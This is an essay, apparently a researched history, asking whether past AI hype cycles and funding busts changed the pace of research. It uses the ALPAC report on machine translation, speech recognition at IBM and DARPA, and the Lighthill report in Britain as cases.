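# Do past AI hype cycles and disappointments change the pace of research?

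## How a disappointment could speed up or slow down research

Artificial intelligence (AI), the branch of computer science that tries to make machines do things for which people need intelligence, took shape in the mid-1950s. Most accounts of its history describe a series of booms and busts. Researchers promised machines that would reason, translate or see, and governments and companies funded the work. When the machines fell short, some of the sponsors left. An AI winter is a period when funding and interest fall sharply after such promises fail. Some people think the winters held the field back and gave countries that escaped them a head start. Others think the winters helped the field or made little difference.

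Winters are the low points of a wider pattern, the hype cycle, in which expectations rise beyond what a technology can do, collapse, and sometimes recover. The research firm Gartner drew the pattern as a curve in 1995. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen (2025), in *Semantic Web And Software Agents*, explain that it combines a bell-shaped curve of excitement with an S-shaped curve of technical maturity, which climbs slowly, then fast, then levels off. The result has five stages: a trigger, a peak of inflated expectations, a trough of disillusionment, a slope on which users work out what the technology is good for, and a plateau of ordinary use. In this model, excitement can fall sharply while the technology keeps maturing, so a trough doesn't by itself imply that research has slowed. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen also treat AI as a shifting collection of techniques, each with its own cycle, so one technique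 can do well in a decade when another does badly.

The pace of research is how soon a field reaches a given capability or result, and the direction is how the field divides its effort among rival approaches. A bust can change the pace by taking money away or by changing the direction.

### The approaches and the busts

For most of the period, the main rival approaches were symbolic AI and neural networks. Symbolic AI programs manipulate symbols using hand-written rules of logic. The leading advocates of symbolic AI, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, argued that a system with enough structured facts and premises would eventually show broad intelligence, as IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* recounts.

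An expert system is a narrower, more commercial kind of symbolic program, which applies rules collected from human specialists to a single task. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed the specialists, wrote down candidate rules, ran them on test cases, and traced each mistake to the rule that caused it. Mycin, a system for diagnosing blood infections, had about 600 rules.

A neural network consists of many simple connected units and has no such rules. It learns the strengths of the connections from data. In an early demonstration by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, a network took 50 attempts to learn to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, has dominated AI since the 2010s and produced the large language models behind today's chatbots.

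The historian Thomas Haigh has traced the busts in two columns for Communications of the ACM, the magazine of a large society of computer scientists: *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (2023) and *How the AI Boom Went Bust*. The main episodes are these:

- 1966: ALPAC, a scientific panel with sponsors that included the US Defense Department and the CIA, publishes a damning report on machine translation. American funding for translation research dries up.
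- 1969: Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert publish *Perceptrons*, a book on the limits of single-layer neural networks. Money for network research becomes harder to find.
- 1973: The mathematician James Lighthill reports against ambitious AI research in Britain. In the United States, Congress bars ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, from funding work without a direct military purpose. Many accounts put a first AI winter between 1974 and 1980, though Haigh denies that there was one.
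- Early 1980s: Expert systems set off a boom. Japan announces its Fifth Generation computer project, and the American, British and European programs that follow are partly a response to it.
- 1987: The market for specialized AI computers collapses. At the end of the year ARPA, by now renamed DARPA, abandons its flagship project for a self-driving military vehicle.
- 1990s: Companies drop their expert systems, and the Fifth Generation project ends short of its original goals.

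The name "AI winter" dates from 1984, when the AI business was still booming. At that year's meeting of the American AI association, the Yale professor Drew McDermott introduced a panel on "The Dark Ages of AI". He imagined a worst case in which, in five years, the Pentagon's program would fail, Japan would give up, every startup would go under, and there would be such a backlash "that you can't get money for anything connected with AI". Some people called this the AI winter, he said, after the nuclear winter that scientists were then debating. McDermott thought the scenario unlikely, but Haigh judges that it was coming true by the end of the decade.

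Part of the reason was how the field was funded. Haigh notes that early AI was concentrated in a few well-connected laboratories, needed expensive computers and, above all, failed for decades to produce anything with clear commercial potential. Such a field has to persuade a few rich sponsors that success is close. This brings in more money than its results justify, but also means it loses more when the sponsors change their minds.

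### The case for an untouched community

An AI disappointment in one country might give an advantage to an untouched community, meaning a country or group that had little or no AI research at the time, or whose research kept growing through the disappointment. The argument for this has five premises.

1. The disappointment left skepticism behind, which outlasted the failed projects.
2. The skepticism cost the field money, recruits or ambition.
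3. The losses fell on approaches that later worked.
4. The untouched community does not share the skepticism.
5. The untouched community lacks nothing else of equal weight, including whatever the others learned by failing.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel made a version of this argument in a July 2009 blog post, *Will China Build AGI First?* (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can handle the broad range of problems people can.) He had spent the previous four weeks in China, where he organized a summer school on AGI at Xiamen University. He wrote that American research funders had a "chip" on their shoulder about AI and Chinese funders did not: "There was never an ‘AI winter’ in China". He also found Chinese students less skeptical than Americans about human-like AI. They didn't think it was near, but they didn't share the Western confidence that it was extremely hard.

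Goertzel counted China's lack of an AI winter as only part of one of seven points in the country's favor. Others included economic growth, good mathematical training, cheap skilled labor and a central government able to move resources quickly. He also listed four obstacles: narrow university training, little experience in managing complex software projects, workplaces where people hesitate to criticize their superiors, and isolation from researchers abroad. He concluded that China might overtake other nations if it attracted enough foreign AGI experts. Those experts would come largely from countries where past disappointments had left people wary of AGI.

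He also had a personal stake, since he was discussing research funding with Chinese universities and thinking of moving to China for part of each year. His impression of the students came largely from a summer school that drew fewer of them than he had hoped. His account is decent evidence that a well-placed visitor noticed a difference in attitude, but it doesn't show whether that difference sped up research.

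Other writers support weaker claims. In *Hangul and the "Spring" of Artificial Intelligence Research in South Korea* (2018), the historian Youjung Shin describes the late 1980s and early 1990s as a prosperous time for South Korean research on the brain and AI. Her claim is that the field grew during other countries' AI winter, but a field can grow from a small base and still remain behind. In *A Brief History of AI* (2022), Toosi, Saboury and colleagues say the cuts after ALPAC and Lighthill "slowed the advancement of AI". They don't measure the slowdown or argue that any country gained by avoiding it.

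Much of the argument's force comes from the third premise, since cutting unpromising work would do little to slow research. ALPAC examined machine translation, and Lighthill's sponsors wanted grounds to withdraw money from one laboratory in Edinburgh. This undercuts the claim by Toosi and colleagues that the two reports mostly targeted neural networks, which would have supported the premise directly. Textbooks provide better evidence. Haigh reports that the leading AI textbook of 1977, by Patrick Winston, never mentioned neural networks, and that Elaine Rich's 1983 textbook dismissed them in two sentences because earlier attempts had all failed. Students who learned AI from those books had little reason to try the approach that now dominates the field. Still, both books appeared before the expert-systems crash, and both taught symbolic AI as the successful alternative, so neural networks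 had lost out to a rival approach within AI as well as losing the support of disappointed sponsors.

Skepticism also spreads across borders, which counts against the fourth premise. *Learning from AI Winter* (Shin, 2018), a conference abstract, describes Korean scholars who studied AI abroad, mainly in the United States, and saw enthusiasm there turn to disillusionment in the late 1970s. They came home in the early 1980s wary of praising AI, formed a study group in 1985, and published a newsletter meant to inform readers without raising false hopes. So the founders of a community later counted as untouched by disillusionment had already learned caution from what they saw abroad. *Humans and Machines in the Evolution of AI in Korea* (Zhang, 2016) also points out that Korean AI was not always thriving.

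The fifth premise is in tension with the fourth. Newcomers mostly learn what failed from the same people and books that teach them to be pessimistic. Rich's textbook, for example, passed on one of the few firm results of AI's first twenty years, that intelligence requires a great deal of knowledge and not just clever reasoning, but it also told readers not to bother with neural networks. A student who never saw the book would have missed both. A research community can also miss an AI winter because it started late. An overview of Chinese AI in Communications of the ACM says that China began its research after the United States and Europe, with basic research funding that covered AI from 1986. Such a community may inherit less skepticism, but it also has fewer trained people and less accumulated work.

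### Rival accounts

Disappointment may instead move effort to better ideas. The timing fits fairly well. According to Haigh's next column in Communications of the ACM, the dominant approaches from the 1960s to the 1980s did not draw on statistics or probability, and AI research then shifted toward probabilistic methods. Toosi and colleagues note that during the second winter many groups returned to backpropagation, the standard procedure for training neural networks, which works out how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts it. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen write that work on neural networks continued "despite—or perhaps because of" the troubles of the knowledge-based approach. But by Haigh's account the effort behind the neural network revival began in the 1980s, so the crash at the end of that decade may have strengthened the revival but can hardly have started it.

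A bust may also remove weak work. Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store a company's records in linked tables. Both began as bold ideas whose practicality was disputed, produced impressive prototypes, and were sold by startups with close university ties. Database companies such as Oracle prospered, while expert systems failed because most customers could not build the in-house skills to use them. The success of databases is hard to explain if sponsors had simply turned against ambitious software. The comparison therefore supports the idea that the bust removed weak work in commercial AI, but it leaves open whether research with no product to sell, good or bad, declined along with the companies.

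The last rival explanation is that moods hardly matter compared with computing power and data. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen list among the causes of the present boom the mass of data on the web, new chips that run neural computations in parallel, and better algorithms and network designs. Nobody could have bought those chips in 1990, however optimistic funders were. But better hardware doesn't make every approach work. DARPA's 1983 program rested on the assumption that existing methods for expert systems, language and vision would be ready for large-scale use once computers improved. For some problems, the computation needed grows so fast with size that a faster machine barely helps, and early symbolic programs ran into many of these. Computing power mattered most to methods that could use it, so somebody had to keep working on those methods until the machines arrived.

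### An invented budget

A field can speed up even as its budget shrinks. In a made-up example, a field has a yearly budget of 100 units and gives 5% of it to the one approach that will eventually work. After a bust, the budget falls to 70, but researchers have lost faith in the approach they used to favor, and the one that will work now gets 20%. Its funding has risen from 5 to 14.

Suppose also that the approach needs 140 units of funding in total to produce its result, and that each unit produces the same amount of progress. The second assumption is false, but it simplifies the arithmetic.

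| Invented case | Yearly budget | Share for the working approach | Its yearly funding | Years to the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bust | 100 | 5% | 5 | 28 |
| Bust, effort moves to it | 70 | 20% | 14 | 10 |
| Bust, cuts fall evenly | 70 | 5% | 3.5 | 40 |
| Bust, cuts fall hardest on it | 70 | 2% | 1.4 | 100 |

The bust helps if the approach's new share of the budget is above about 7.1%, and hurts if it is lower, because 7.1% of the reduced budget of 70 equals the original 5. The first row shows what would happen in a neighboring country that had no bust, with the same original budget of 100 divided the same way. That country would reach the result eighteen years after the one that had a bust and changed course.

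If the result also needs a computer that nobody can build before year 20, the redirected field can't finish until then, and its lead over the untouched neighbor falls from 18 years to 8. If the computer arrives in year 30 instead, both of those fields finish that year. The field whose cuts fell evenly still takes 40 years, because its groundwork isn't finished when the computer arrives. So a bust can delay a result by cutting support for the right approach, even when computing power sets the earliest possible date.

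### Why pace is hard to measure

Applying such a table to real history requires knowing the shares, but usually nobody recorded them. Historians use the figures that exist, and these conflict. In the five years after 1973, when elite laboratories faced tighter funding, membership of the ACM's special interest group on AI nearly tripled, by Haigh's count. Funding also measures spending rather than progress, and a field can spend a great deal on work that leads nowhere.

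Word counts can mislead in a different way, by missing research done under other names. Haigh uses Google's Ngram service, which tracks how often phrases appear in a large body of English text. By 2010 the phrase "artificial intelligence" appeared less than a third as often as at its 1980s peak, and its use was still declining. Yet interest in deep learning surged about two years later. Researchers had been doing the relevant work under names such as machine learning and pattern recognition, much as McDermott had predicted when he imagined everyone hurriedly renaming their projects. Haigh also warns that the decline may not match experience outside the United States and Britain.

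Publication counts reflect research activity, but they depend on which publications are classified as AI. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen describe a boom between 2000 and 2010 in work on the Semantic Web, a plan to label web pages so that programs could reason about them. The work drew heavily on symbolic AI, but the ACM's classification of computer science puts it under information systems. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen also collected sixteen illustrations of AI's history and rescaled them to a common "temperature" from −10 to +10. The combined illustrations show a winter from about 1995 to 2010, a period that includes the Semantic Web boom. They are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because most such illustrations record an impression of the mood and these aren't all independent. The one by Toosi and colleagues, for example, adapts another on the list. The publication boom isn't good evidence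 of pace either, since the Semantic Web later faded from view.

Authors disagree about when the second winter ended. Some say 1993, Toosi and colleagues say the mid-1990s, and Haigh describes a slump of two decades. Depending on which end date they choose, they can credit the early work on deep learning to the winter or to the recovery.

Even with better figures, the central difficulty is that nobody can observe the same field without its bust. Slow progress after a winter might be the result of the winter. It might equally have the same cause as the winter, because sponsors tend to leave when the problems turn out to be hard, and the problems stay hard after they leave. It is also unclear which alternative history to compare with. Without the crash of the late 1980s, the field would have kept its boom-time money, but without the whole cycle, including the inflated promises, much of that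 money would never have arrived.

We can't observe how research would have gone without the disappointment. One substitute is to compare countries, but they differ in wealth, training, computers and when they started AI research, as well as in what they remember of past disappointments. A closer comparison is within the disappointed field, between an insulated community, meaning a group whose funder or institution protected it, and the groups that lost their support. Both read the same journals and could buy the same machines. However, funders don't choose at random whom to protect, so a protected group that did well may have been better to begin with.

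## Machine translation and speech recognition after the ALPAC report of 1966

Machine translation lost most of its American sponsors in the 1960s, but researchers in other countries carried on, which allows a comparison between countries. A comparison within the United States is also possible, because an IBM laboratory kept its funding for speech recognition, a closely related problem, and later turned to translation.

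### What the committee compared

By 1964 the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation had funded machine translation for about a decade. They asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice, and the Academy set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Laboratories, chaired the committee. Two members had worked on machine translation and become disillusioned with it, according to Hutchins's *ALPAC* (1996).

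ALPAC's report, *Language and Machines* (1966), recognized two reasons to fund such research. It could be intellectually challenging and relevant to an agency's mission, or it could promise early savings, better performance or an answer to an operational need. The committee decided that most of the funding had been for practical reasons, so it judged the work by practical results. It compared machines with human translators at one job, translating Russian documents into English for American scientists and officials.

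Human translators were plentiful. About 500 were looking for work through the US Employment Service, and one government translation service had 4,000 under contract but used only about 300 in an average month. Agencies paid between $9 and $66 per 1,000 words. When the committee estimated the cost of raw computer output, it included readers' time and assumed that they needed twice as long as with a good human translation. On that basis, Hutchins reports, human translation was cheaper for any document with more than 20 readers.

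Machine translation was also slow in practice. The Air Force's system took an average of 109 days to deliver a document, or 44 days for urgent ones. Outside contractors usually took 65 days plus 1.3 days per 1,000 words, which beat the 109-day average for documents under about 34,000 words. The fastest regular human service guaranteed 50 pages in 15 days. But the delays in the Air Force system came from queues, production and human editing, so they are weak evidence about the translation program itself.

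The committee judged translation quality partly from a study by the American Institutes for Research, which tested readers on the same Russian documents in three versions: a human translation, raw machine output, and machine output corrected by an editor. The table gives the results relative to readers of the human translation.

| Subject and version | Accuracy | Reading speed | Comprehension level |
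|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, raw output | 10% lower | 21% slower | 29% lower |
| Physics, edited output | 3% lower | 11% slower | 13% lower |
| Earth sciences, raw output | 16% lower | 21% slower | 25% lower |
| Earth sciences, edited output | 5% lower | 11% slower | 23% lower |

Human editing restored most of the accuracy of machine translations but eliminated the savings in time and money. When Georgetown University's project tried to produce useful translations in 1962, the edited versions took slightly longer than ordinary human translation and cost more. ALPAC concluded that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text without human editing, and that nobody was likely to do so soon.

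Hutchins agrees that the translations were poor but thinks the committee's comparison was biased. It compared the output of general-purpose systems, two of them still prototypes, with the polished results of a 1954 demonstration that handled only a few chosen sentences. The committee also quoted at length a translator who disliked editing machine output. In the underlying study, eight translators found editing harder than translating, eight found it easier, and six saw no difference.

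### What it recommended and what sponsors did

The committee listed nine subjects worth supporting. Most concerned the work of human translators, such as delays, reference books and translations that nobody read. The first was "practical methods for evaluation of translations". The committee accepted that research on machine translation could continue as science, but foresaw no practical gain from it.

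Before publication, some people at the Academy feared that sponsors who read the report by itself would also stop funding computational linguistics, the study of language with computers. Pierce therefore added a request for $2.5 to $3 million a year for that field, spread over four or five centers. This was more than the government had been spending each year on machine translation. ALPAC put the total for machine translation at $20 million over ten years, but Hutchins puts it nearer $12–13 million, because ALPAC's figure included conferences, foreign grants and a good deal of computer equipment.

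Sponsors followed the ALPAC report's negative advice, and Hutchins says the report ended substantial American funding for machine translation for about twenty years. The decline had already begun. Projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan ended in 1962, Georgetown received no funding after 1963, and Harvard's project ended in 1964. Nelson (1967) listed only a few American institutions with projects, including the University of Texas, Georgetown and the CIA. Wayne State University's project continued until 1972. The Texas project stopped in 1975 and resumed in 1978 with money from the German company Siemens.

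The report also left a stigma. Hutchins recalls that for years researchers kept quiet about their interest in machine translation, and that a 1984 conference held a panel on when the next ALPAC report was due. This is good evidence that skepticism can outlast the projects that caused it.

### Translation outside the United States

American agencies mostly wanted to read Russian, but Canada's government had to publish in both English and French, and the European Commission worked in several official languages. Researchers at the University of Montreal built Météo, which began translating weather forecasts into French in the late 1970s. Forecasts use few words and few sentence patterns, so hand-written rules could cover them. The European Commission adopted Systran, a general-purpose system also based on rules, in 1976.

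Systran came out of the American research that ALPAC had criticized. Its designer, Peter Toma, had left the Georgetown project in 1962 to set up a company. Hutchins thinks a forerunner of Systran produced one of the four translations that the committee printed as typical of the field's output. A European buyer with more translation to do could therefore use technology that American sponsors had turned down.

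Hutchins argues that the report made American research more insular and damaged its work on handling several languages, while Europe and Japan continued to make progress. American officials began to correct this only around 1992, when they commissioned a study of Japanese machine translation. Other countries did gain a lead in building and using translation systems, but it's less clear that escaping American skepticism gave them that lead, since they also had stronger reasons to want the systems.

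Canada did not keep its lead when the method changed. In 1987, researchers at IBM in New York State began building a translator that learned from existing translations instead of following hand-written rules. Their data came from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which were ideal because they were kept in both English and French. Learning from existing translations later became the dominant approach in the field.

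### Pierce's attack on speech recognition

IBM's method came from speech recognition, which Pierce had also attacked. In a 1969 letter to the Journal of the Acoustical Society of America, he complained that the subject's glamour attracted money that its results didn't justify. *Fred Jelinek* (Liberman, 2010) quotes his two other arguments at length. The first was that people understand speech partly by guessing from what they know, so a general recognizer would need the intelligence and linguistic knowledge of a native speaker. The second was that the work "has been an experience, not an experiment", because researchers built elaborate systems, watched them fail in obscure ways and learned nothing certain.

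Liberman, a linguist, believes that Pierce's letter did more damage than the translation report, and that together they halted most American research in both fields. Furui (2015), in *Whither Speech Recognition?*, writes that Bell Laboratories, Pierce's employer, stopped its speech recognition research, and that Fumitada Itakura, on assignment from the Japanese telephone company NTT, restarted it several years later.

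Work in other countries had continued. According to *Intelligence is not Artificial*, an online history, Taras Vintsiuk in Kiev invented dynamic time warping in the late 1960s, which stretches or compresses a recording so that a program can match words spoken at different speeds. Two researchers at the Japanese company NEC refined it in 1970. Americans were soon using it too, in a program that the Pentagon's ARPA began in 1971. Any head start the researchers in Kiev and Tokyo had was short, because anyone who read about the technique could use it.

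ARPA's Speech Understanding Research program also shows that Liberman overstates the damage. Only two years after Pierce's letter, the agency was funding speech research at Carnegie Mellon University and several other institutions. KubeDojo's *The DARPA SUR Program*, an unsigned and fairly weak source, lists the program's main targets as a vocabulary of about 1,000 words and an error rate under 10% in understanding sentences, by 1976. The program ended that year, and the agency declared it a success because it had met its goals. Yet large-scale government funding for speech recognition didn't resume until the mid-1980s.

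The program's goals were hard to interpret because a recognizer's job is much easier if the rules of the task allow only a few words at each point in a sentence. Frederick Jelinek, who led IBM's speech group, preferred a measure called perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the system has to choose among. *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (Jelinek, 2009) puts the perplexity of ARPA's task at 2, against about 7 for the first task his own group attempted. His figures need some caution because he was a rival writing more than thirty years later. Still, a sponsor who heard only that the program had met its targets couldn't have known how much it had achieved.

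### How IBM's method worked

IBM set up its speech group in 1972 for commercial reasons. Jelinek recalls that people at IBM feared customers would soon have all the computing power they needed, and speech recognition was likely to need a lot more. Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, adds that smaller computers were starting to compete with IBM's mainframes. IBM funded the research itself. Jelinek was an information theorist, trained in the mathematics of sending messages over unreliable channels, and by his account only four members of the original group knew anything about speech.

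His group treated speech as a message that had passed through such a channel. The speaker starts with a string of words, W, and the computer receives only the sound, A. It has to find the W that is most probable given A, and by the rules of probability this is the W that maximizes

P(A | W) × P(W)

The first factor is the probability that those words would produce that sound, and the second is the probability that someone would say those words. For example, "two tickets" and "too tickets" sound the same, so only the second factor can distinguish them. It is higher for "two tickets" because people say that far more often.

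To estimate the second factor, the group counted three-word sequences in a large body of text. If "in the" appears 1,000 times and "in the morning" appears 20 times, the estimated probability that "morning" follows "in the" is 20/1,000, or 2%. A sequence that never appears in the text would get a probability of zero, so the recognizer would always get it wrong. To avoid this, the group blended the three-word counts with counts of pairs and single words, which gave unseen sequences a small probability.

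A program can do all this without knowing what a ticket is. Pierce was right that listeners guess from what they know, but he didn't foresee how much of that knowledge a program could replace by counting. The counting required a great deal of text, which was hard to find before the web. According to Haigh, IBM's best source was 100 million words of legal documents it had transcribed while defending itself against antitrust cases.

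By 1984 the system could transcribe sentences from a 5,000-word vocabulary if the speaker paused between words and had first trained it on their voice. Accounts of its speed conflict. Jelinek remembers that it used several special processors and gave results almost immediately, while Haigh says a mainframe needed a whole night for each sentence.

Translation used the same equation as speech recognition, with different variables. To translate a French sentence F, the program finds the English sentence E that maximizes P(F | E) × P(E), as if the speaker had thought in English and the French were a garbled version. When the group submitted its first results to a 1988 conference, the reviewer rejected them and wrote that by 1950 experts had universally recognized the statistical approach as mistaken.

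The reviewer's contempt had little to do with ALPAC. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, warned in 1956 that the field had become a bandwagon and that its popularity might collapse overnight. Liberman says that by 1972, speech and language researchers had largely forgotten information theory. He attributes this to the linguist Noam Chomsky, who argued in 1957 that statistics could not capture grammar, and to AI researchers who saw intelligence as applied logic. Chomsky later called the probability of a sentence a useless notion, and Ney (2012), in *Statistical Approach to ASR and NLP*, writes that most experts in language processing and AI agreed with him. An approach that later worked fell out of favor after a wave of hype, but mainly because researchers were persuaded by a rival theory.

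### How shared tests answered the skeptics

In 1986 Charles Wayne started a new speech program at DARPA, formerly ARPA. He adopted what became known as the common task method, in which research groups work on the same problem with the same data and scoring.

1. The funder chooses a task and gives every group the same recordings and transcripts for training.
2. Each group runs its system on a separate set of test recordings.
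3. A program scores the results using a formula that everyone has agreed on in advance.
4. The groups repeat the exercise at regular intervals and compare methods as well as scores.

The usual score for speech recognition is the word error rate, which is the number of words the system got wrong, left out or added, divided by the number of words spoken. If a speaker says 20 words and the system gets two wrong, leaves one out and adds one, it has made four errors, a rate of 20%.

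These steps directly address Pierce's second complaint. Fixed data prevents a group from picking the sentences its system handles best, and an automatic score prevents it from judging its own output generously. Regular comparison shows whether the funding is producing any progress, so a skeptical official can renew the program a few years at a time without trusting the researchers or understanding their methods. It also helps the researchers, who can see which rival's change lowered the error rate and copy it.

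Many of them disliked it at first, and Liberman says some felt they were back in kindergarten. But the tests helped win converts. In Google Research's *Remembering Fred Jelinek*, the language researcher Bob Moore recalls hearing Jelinek speak in 1984 and being sure the approach could not be useful. About five years later, Moore began meeting Jelinek regularly, partly at DARPA's meetings, and gradually changed his mind.

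In the mid-1990s speech researchers estimated that word error rates were halving about every two years. The numbers don't form a single curve, because the tasks also became harder, moving from small vocabularies to unrestricted ones and to telephone conversations. Some researchers thought that machines made about ten times as many errors as people and that steady improvement would close the gap. Levinson (1995) disagreed in *Speech recognition technology* and called for a revolution in the field's thinking. If error rates had kept halving every two years, a tenfold gap would have closed in less than seven years. The gap evidently remained, since Jelinek still described speech recognition as unsolved in 2009. But a year later Liberman wrote that many small improvements, with no major breakthrough, had made both speech recognition and machine translation workable for many purposes.

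Translation was harder to score, because a sentence can have many good translations. The standard automatic measure, BLEU, counts the short word sequences that a machine translation shares with human ones. It dates from 2002, 36 years after Pierce's committee put evaluation methods at the top of its list.

### Did skepticism cause the improvement?

IBM's statistical work owed little to skepticism. The company had its own money and a commercial motive, and the people it hired brought the central idea from their training. Pierce's letter may have helped by reducing the competition, but IBM would have had much the same reasons to start even if he had not written it.

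The case that past disappointment shaped research is stronger for DARPA's shared tests. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, state that in the mid-1980s no program without such an emphasis on evaluation could have won funding, at least in America. Liberman thinks that DARPA's main motive at first was to convince skeptics that the new program would avoid glamour and deceit. The two accounts agree, and Church and Liberman both knew the field at the time, but both also favored statistical methods and may have been inclined to tell the story as one of rigor replacing hype.

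But skepticism didn't produce the idea of shared tests. Church and Hestness note that researchers in information retrieval, the study of searching collections of documents, had used them since the 1960s. IBM's group was already comparing methods on fixed data, and Jelinek wanted to share the cost of dictionaries and text collections with others. Skepticism also wasn't enough to get the tests adopted. If it had been, American translation research might have had them soon after 1966, but its sponsors withdrew instead. The tests came into use when an official had money to spend and had to justify spending it.

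It is also hard to say how much of the later progress came from the tests, because other possible causes grew alongside them. In its summary of a history by Liberman and Wayne, AAAI, the American AI association, credits DARPA's steady multiyear funding, larger data collections and faster computers as well. The method also had a drawback. Church and Hestness worry that publication has come to depend on better scores and little else, and Church has written that the statistical movement he helped start had left little room for other kinds of work.

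### The years lost

American translation research went about twenty years without substantial government money, and speech recognition about ten. How much this slowed research depends on what the money would have funded. In ARPA's program of the 1970s, most groups relied on stored patterns and hand-written rules. The exception was Dragon, built by James and Janet Baker, two graduate students at Carnegie Mellon, which used the same kind of statistical model as IBM. Jelinek considered it clearly the best system in the program. If later funding had been distributed the same way, most of it would have gone to approaches that the field eventually dropped, but some would have gone to people like the Bakers, both of whom IBM later hired.

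The computers of the time would also have limited the pace of progress. If a mainframe really did need a night to transcribe one sentence in 1984, statistical methods could not have been very useful in 1970, however much funding sponsors provided.

Researchers could have collected data and designed tests before better machines arrived. The Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes text and recordings to researchers, opened only in 1992. According to Cieri, Liberman, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing*, it was founded to fix a shortage of shareable data that was holding the field back. A patient sponsor could have paid for much of that work in the 1970s. Pierce himself had asked in 1966 for language research on a larger scale, because small experiments had proved misleading. A reasonable guess is that the withdrawal of funding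 delayed these collections by about ten years. The shared tests make up for some of that delay, but only to the extent that DARPA would not have adopted them without pressure from skeptics.

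## Britain and the United States after the Lighthill report of 1973

Seven years after the ALPAC report on machine translation, James Lighthill, who had never worked on AI, questioned whether AI was a single field. Many histories blame him for a first AI winter, in Britain and beyond. But most of the British evidence comes from one university, Edinburgh, and in the United States an unrelated law was probably the main cause of tighter funding.

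### Why the council wanted a report

In the early 1970s the Science Research Council (SRC), the main sponsor of science at British universities, was receiving a growing number of applications for AI research. In September 1971 its chairman, Brian Flowers, asked James Lighthill, an authority on fluid flow, to assess the subject. The Centre for Scientific Archives' *LIGHTHILL, (Michael) James*, a catalogue of his papers, quotes a neutral request for a view of AI, "its achievements, its practitioners, its promise and its needs". But Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, argues from the same papers that the council gave the supposedly independent report a preliminary steer. In a talk on the Archives of IT website, he calls Flowers's letter "an incredible steer".

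The SRC had reasons to worry. Howe, who led one of the research groups at Edinburgh, writes in *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University* (2007) that the SRC knew the university's senior AI researchers disagreed about the aims of the field and got on badly. Bushell, an archivist at the Royal Society, adds that the SRC was disappointed by the results and seems to have worried about the cost of the American computers that researchers wanted. Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, makes the strongest claim, that the report's purpose was to justify taking money away from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh.

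Lighthill spent 39 days on the report and finished it in July 1972. Agar traces Lighthill's criticism to his career-long belief that the best research stays close to practical problems. If Agar is right, Lighthill would probably have disliked general AI research even if it had been going fairly well. That would make the report a less typical example of a sponsor reacting to broken promises than it first appears.

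### Three kinds of research

Lighthill (1973), in *Lighthill Report*, sorted AI research into three categories by purpose.

| Category | Purpose | Examples | Lighthill's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: advanced automation | Replace people at particular tasks | Reading printed text, speech recognition, factory assembly | Some respectable results, well short of expectations |
| B: building robots, the "bridge" between A and C | Imitate human abilities in a small artificial world | Hand-eye robots, chess programs, conversation about toy blocks | Failure |
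| C: computer studies of the nervous system | Explain how brains and minds work | Models of vision, memory and language | Some respectable results, mostly for psychology |

Lighthill thought AI made sense as one field only if category B connected the other two categories, automation and brain modelling, and he saw little sign that it did. Over the next 25 years, he expected automation to move closer to engineering, brain modelling to join psychology and neurobiology, and category B to lose prestige and then funding.

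This argument depended heavily on how Lighthill sorted the research. Michie complained that Lighthill had put chess programs in category B but robots that pack parcels in A. By 1973 Freddy II, a robot built by Michie's colleagues, could assemble objects from a heap of parts, and Lighthill considered automatic assembly one of the most promising branches of category A. Michie also objected that Lighthill had visited Edinburgh without asking to see the robots. Yet Agar found that Lighthill's map of the field closely resembled one Michie had drawn for the SRC several years earlier.

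Lighthill put research on neural networks in category C and thought it could be valuable if the theorists learned enough biology. An official who followed his advice could have kept funding neural networks as brain science. The work Lighthill wanted to stop was mostly symbolic AI and robotics.

### Why searching takes too long

Lighthill singled out one general cause of AI's disappointments, the combinatorial explosion. Many AI programs solved problems by searching through possible sequences of actions. If a program has *n* options at each step and the solution takes *r* steps, there are *n*<sup>*r*</sup> sequences to consider.

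Lighthill did not expect better hardware to make general-purpose methods practical, because the number of sequences to check grows so quickly with each added step. With 10 options at each step, a six-step problem has a million sequences and a twelve-step problem has a trillion. A computer that checks a million sequences a second can finish the six-step problem in one second, but it needs more than eleven days for the twelve-step problem. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only three more steps in the same eleven days.

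The usual remedy is a heuristic, a rule of thumb for deciding which options to ignore. If a heuristic eliminates eight of the ten options at each step, the twelve-step problem shrinks from a trillion sequences to 4,096. But the heuristic may eliminate the right answer, and it only postpones the explosion. With two options per step, a forty-step problem still has more than a trillion sequences.

Lighthill complained that AI programs relied on heuristics supplied by people and did well only when programmers had built in a lot of detailed knowledge about a narrow subject. His best example was Dendral, which worked out the structure of chemicals from laboratory measurements. He also admired Terry Winograd's program for discussing blocks on an imaginary table, but he pointed out that it needed a large computer and conversed slowly, even though its world was tiny. He thought it unrealistic to expect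 a general system that could learn and handle a large body of knowledge before the end of the century.

That forecast proved correct, but Lighthill was less accurate about learning from examples. He thought it could work in speech recognition only for tiny vocabularies, such as the ten digits. Within about a decade, IBM's statistical system handled far larger ones, using an approach he had hardly considered.

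### The replies

The SRC published the report in 1973 together with four replies. The longest came from Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, who wanted the B in category B to stand for basic research. He thought its purpose was to find out what kinds of mechanism can produce intelligent behavior, whether or not they are useful in industry or occur in brains. He said AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion for years and were already looking for good ways to use heuristics. Nobody could yet tell how much the heuristics would help. He also argued that categories A and C depended on B for new ideas and trained people.

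Michie defended robots as a way for AI researchers to test theories of intelligence, just as engineers build wind tunnels to test theories of aerodynamics. He also complained that Lighthill had read the work of leading American researchers without asking for their opinions.

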